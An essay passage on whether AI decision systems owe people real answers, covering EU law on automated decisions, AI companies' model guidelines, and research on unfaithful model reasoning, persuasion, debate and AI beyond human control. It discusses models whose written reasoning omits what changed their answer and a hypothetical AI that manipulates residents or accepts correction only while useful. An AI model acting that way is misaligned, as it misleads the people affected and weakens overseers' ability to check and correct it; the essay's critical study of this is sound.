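A standard paragraph can be a real answer to a demand. If an office moved forty people for the same reason, it can honestly send all forty the same explanation.

Most of the tests in the last column require many cases, so an auditor could run them better than the resident, who has only one letter and one reply. If a panel upholds 97% of the AI's decisions, either the AI is nearly always right or the panel is approving whatever it sees. To check, the auditor could slip 20 decisions she knows are wrong into the panel's next 1,000 cases and count how many it catches.

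### Why a refusal can be an answer

A man asks a librarian to let him keep a book for another week, and she refuses because someone else has reserved it. She has considered whether he should keep the book, decided that the other reader has a better claim, and told him so. He can check the reservation or argue that he asked first. If she had renewed the book only because he was starting to shout, he would have got what he wanted without anyone considering whether he was entitled to it.

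Respecting people can't always mean doing what they ask, because their demands can conflict. Two residents may both want a doctor's last opening. On Darwall's account they have the same basic authority, so the system owes the one who loses a reason she could accept as one person among others. Giving the opening to whoever complains most would fail to respect the other resident.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a case in which national parliaments got their way without persuading the European Commission. Parliaments can object that a proposed EU law concerns something better left to member states, and if enough of them do, the Commission has to review the proposal. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said the proposal lacked political support among governments,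 and it did not accept the parliaments' objection. It at least told them that their arguments hadn't persuaded it, whereas a system that manages people might have pretended that they had.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards, so the resident's protection would depend heavily on how her country had authorised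 the city AI.

A woman in Austria, known in court as CK, tried to get an explanation under these rules. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the result. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by not properly explaining the assessment. The firm gave her no further information, and the dispute over enforcement eventually reached the EU's highest court.

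In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The right is mainly meant to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. A company can't satisfy it by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

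The word "actually" matters to the resident because it rules out an explanation chosen only for sounding good, but somebody has to be able to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna proposed giving CK a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

An accurate explanation may not justify a decision. If the firm told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would know what had counted against her and could object that her address shouldn't matter. The firm would then have to consider that objection.

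Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to process the data (the "controller") is answerable, not the scoring software. But the article covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid it by having an official sign off each decision. The rules may also change, since a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski 2026, *AI Act*).

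The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem of officials who merely sign off on an AI's output. *Article 86* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must provide these explanations even if a human makes the decision based on the system's output.

The right covers only certain high-risk uses, in areas such as education, employment and essential services. It could cover a school place and perhaps a doctor, but probably not a bus timetable. Kowalski explains that a system in one of these areas can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, and that its provider makes this assessment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the new right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's.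 The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Article 86 itself does not provide a right to a review or a remedy.

It is also unclear when people can use the right. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with exceptions. The amending regulation published by the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed the main rules on the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. However, the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems count as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. If someone demands an explanation before December 2027, the deployer could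 therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before those rules start, the Act generally applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that installed its AI in 2027 and did not change its design might therefore owe residents no explanation under the Act until 2030, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

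The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) comes closest to requiring all five steps, but only for people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, the courier whose app lowered her acceptance rate because she refused to ride down a flooded road can ask the platform to explain a decision that its software made or supported. She can also discuss the facts with a human contact who has the authority to do the job. If the platform suspends her account, a person must make that decision, and she must get written reasons by the day it takes effect.

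She can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible, and take steps to avoid similar decisions. The staff who oversee the software must have the power to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, which relieves some of the pressure to approve whatever the software decides.

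The directive also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional or psychological states. A platform could not lawfully treat the courier's complaint as data about her mood, as the city AI does with the resident's letter. It could still send her an insincere reply that met every deadline, because even a law that requires reasons and remedies can't easily make anyone be moved by a claim.

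### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to treat people. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence her, it should take that as a sign that it may be manipulating her. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

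Both companies want their models to disagree openly with users who are making a mistake while leaving them to run their own lives. If a woman insists on a training plan that the model thinks is too hard, the model should tell her so and then usually help her with the plan. Flattering her or secretly making the plan easier would violate both companies' standards.

The rules on explanation are weaker. Both companies want a model to make clear that it is declining a request, but neither requires it always to explain why. Withholding the reason can be justified, since a detailed explanation of why a chemistry question is dangerous might help someone make a poison. But if the refusal concerned the woman's own life and explaining it carried no such risk, she could reasonably ask for an explanation.

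AI companies decide who can overrule their models. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to object to instructions, including Anthropic's own, and to decline to take part in what it considers wrong. But Claude must not use deception or sabotage to stop Anthropic from correcting it or shutting it down. So Claude is supposed to accept being overruled, chiefly by Anthropic. A user can argue with Claude or stop using it, but she can't have it retrained.

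| Arrangement | Who has to answer | What the person can get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation controlling the data | Human intervention, an explanation and a chance to contest | Many decisions in which a human takes part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | An explanation | A review or remedy |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | Reasons, human review, and correction or compensation | Anyone who isn't a platform worker |
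| Anthropic's constitution | In conversation, the model; otherwise Anthropic | Honest disagreement and open refusals | An enforceable right for users |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | In conversation, the model; otherwise OpenAI | Honest disagreement and open refusals | An enforceable right for users |

Both companies can also change their documents, and a model may not behave as its developer intended. The European laws put the duty on organisations, so they do not have to decide whether an AI can be responsible. This probably helps the resident, since she can take a city council to court.

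### Stated reasons and actual reasons

An organisation can't pass on a model's actual reasons if the model doesn't report them accurately. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

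Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of honesty. The companies have since replaced these models, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones. If the city AI behaved like the tested models, it might move the resident because of something in her profile but explain the move with three paragraphs about clinic capacity.

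A model can also give a good justification that doesn't describe what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed that it ended in 5. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

With an arithmetic problem, this hardly matters because anyone can check the answer. The resident needs to know what really counted in her case because she can't work out the right doctor on her own and compare.

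People are often wrong about their own reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. If the clinic manager is like these shoppers, he may sincerely give the resident a reason that isn't the one that moved him.

But even if he doesn't know his own mind very well, he can still commit himself to the reason he gives. If he tells her that he moved her because her old doctor had no room, and she shows him that the doctor had room, he has to move her back or admit that he needs another reason. He also has to apply the same reason to other patients.

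Engineers could hold an AI to its explanations in the same way, by reversing a decision whenever the stated reason turns out to be false. A system might then learn to give vague reasons, such as "operational needs", that no evidence could contradict, so an auditor would have to reject those too. It would often be simpler for the council to choose a rule itself, such as moving the most recently registered patients when a doctor's list is full, and have the software apply it. The council could then explain the decision without relying on the software to report its own reasons.

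### Whether people feel disrespected

People sometimes feel that a machine has been rude to them even though they know it didn't intend to be. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, mention self-checkout machines that publicly shamed shoppers for not scanning an item properly. They also imagine a fitness app writing "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" They argue that designers should judge a system partly by how people feel it treats them, and that this matters morally whatever the system can intend.

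Experiments suggest that people object to decisions made by algorithms, though not always because they feel ignored. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought the same personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human did. They assumed the algorithm had left out context and qualities that are hard to measure. This is mainly a worry about accuracy, so perfect service would remove the grounds for it.

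*AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), by Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, studied respect directly. Participants imagined decisions in six areas of personnel management. They generally felt more respected when a human made the decision, but they also felt more respected when the decision was in their favour. On some measures, they preferred a favourable decision by an AI to an unfavourable one by a human. A defender of perfect service might expect this, since most of the city AI's decisions would please people.

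People also care who they think is replying to them. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues reported nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to a human. This may be because people want somebody to have understood them, or because they are prejudiced against machines. Either way, a city could make its residents feel better by lying to them and putting a clerk's name on the AI's letters.

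An older experiment shows more plainly that feeling fairly treated is a poor test of whether someone has been answered. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinions beforehand, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A managing system could therefore make people feel fairly treated by inviting comments that it never considers.

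The resident could still have her complaint even if everyone in the city felt respected. The findings matter more to anyone who hopes public pressure will make companies answer people, because people who feel heard are unlikely to demand answers.

### Creatures too weak to resist

All these legal duties depend on people being able to enforce them against organisations run by other people, who are roughly their equals. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a case without that equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoked them.

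Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They could have no property or rights against us, and would keep what they had only by our permission. He would not call this relationship a society, because a society requires a degree of equality.

If a future AI were as far above us as Hume's humans are above these creatures, its perfect service would be gentle usage. The residents would have excellent doctors, but none of them could claim one as a right. Hume's reasoning depends on his view that people develop rules of justice because the rules are useful to everyone they bind. Someone with complete power over others gains little by following rules about what belongs to them.

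The passage is hard to dismiss if it is read as a prediction. People who can't make anyone feel their resentment often don't get answers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* gives the contrasting example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military emergency in sixteen days and resigned. His community expected dictators to give up power and could punish those who didn't. Perhaps nobody could put a vastly more capable AI under that kind of pressure.

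The passage is much less convincing as a claim about what the strong owe the weak. Hume's creatures are rational and capable of resentment, so they could presumably judge that we had wronged them and demand that we stop. On Darwall's account, that is enough for standing, whether or not they can enforce their demand. Hume added that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. If the creatures' weakness cancelled their rights, it would be hard to explain why treating conquered people that way was unjust.

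The AI might also answer people without any pressure. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers a capable system that accepts correction because it sees that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. This would be better than relying on its kindness alone, but the system would answer people only while their trust was useful, not because they were entitled to an answer.

### Answers nobody can check

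Even an AI that tried to answer people might not be able to give them answers they could judge. But some conclusions are hard to reach and easy to check. Few people could quickly find two numbers that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, if the city AI discovers an unexpected drug interaction, it may be able to point the resident to a blood test that shows it, in which case its greater ability doesn't prevent it from answering her.

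Other reasons leave her with nothing to check. Suppose the AI moved her because of ten thousand small effects on her life over thirty years. She could wait and see how her life went, but she would never find out how it would have gone with the old doctor. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether people were measuring its success properly, and that it could influence the measurements.

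Persuasion makes this worse, and AI systems already persuade people better than elite debaters do, though they don't win over everyone. Suppose an AI could convince the resident of anything, and 90 of every 100 decisions it makes about her are justified. She would accept its explanation every time, so her acceptance would be no evidence that a decision is justified, and the chance that it is would stay at 90%. If she instead accepted the explanations for all 90 justified decisions but rejected those for five of the ten unjustified ones, her acceptance would raise that chance to about 95% (90 out of 95). More importantly, she would catch five of the mistakes.

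Another AI might help her. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, because the model arguing for the right answer also got better at exposing the other's errors.

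But the judges lacked only the story, and the debaters could quote verified passages from it. People could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. The result therefore applies mostly to cases where the AI knows more than the resident, and much less to cases where she could not understand its reasons.

If an AI always persuades someone, and she can't check its explanation, I think that explanation is at best half an answer. The AI may have done its part if it considered her claim and honestly reported its reasons. But someone who is being addressed can reject the reason she is given, and she can't do that with an AI that always persuades her. She also can't tell an honest explanation from a perfect imitation. She would be right not to settle for this where she could get a fuller answer.

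An honest system could leave her more room to make up her own mind by presenting its case plainly, including the best objections, and letting her discuss it with somebody else before she replied. It would then be deliberately less persuasive than it could be, as a considerate expert sometimes is with a nervous client. She would have to trust it to do this, though an auditor might be able to check whether anyone ever won an argument against it.

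If the system can't give the resident reasons that she can judge, it can still answer her demand by complying. The choice of doctor is largely hers, so the system can tell her that it thinks she is making a mistake and then give her back her old doctor, even though that doctor might be worse. To stop the system from talking her out of her demand, the city could treat the demand as standing unless she withdrew it after speaking to someone independent.

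This won't work for decisions that affect everyone at once, such as which streets to close in a flood, because people may want opposite things and the system can't comply with all of them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* suggests confining such an authority to areas where people can judge it by its results. People can see whether the flood reached their houses, but they may not be able to tell whether another plan would have kept more houses dry.
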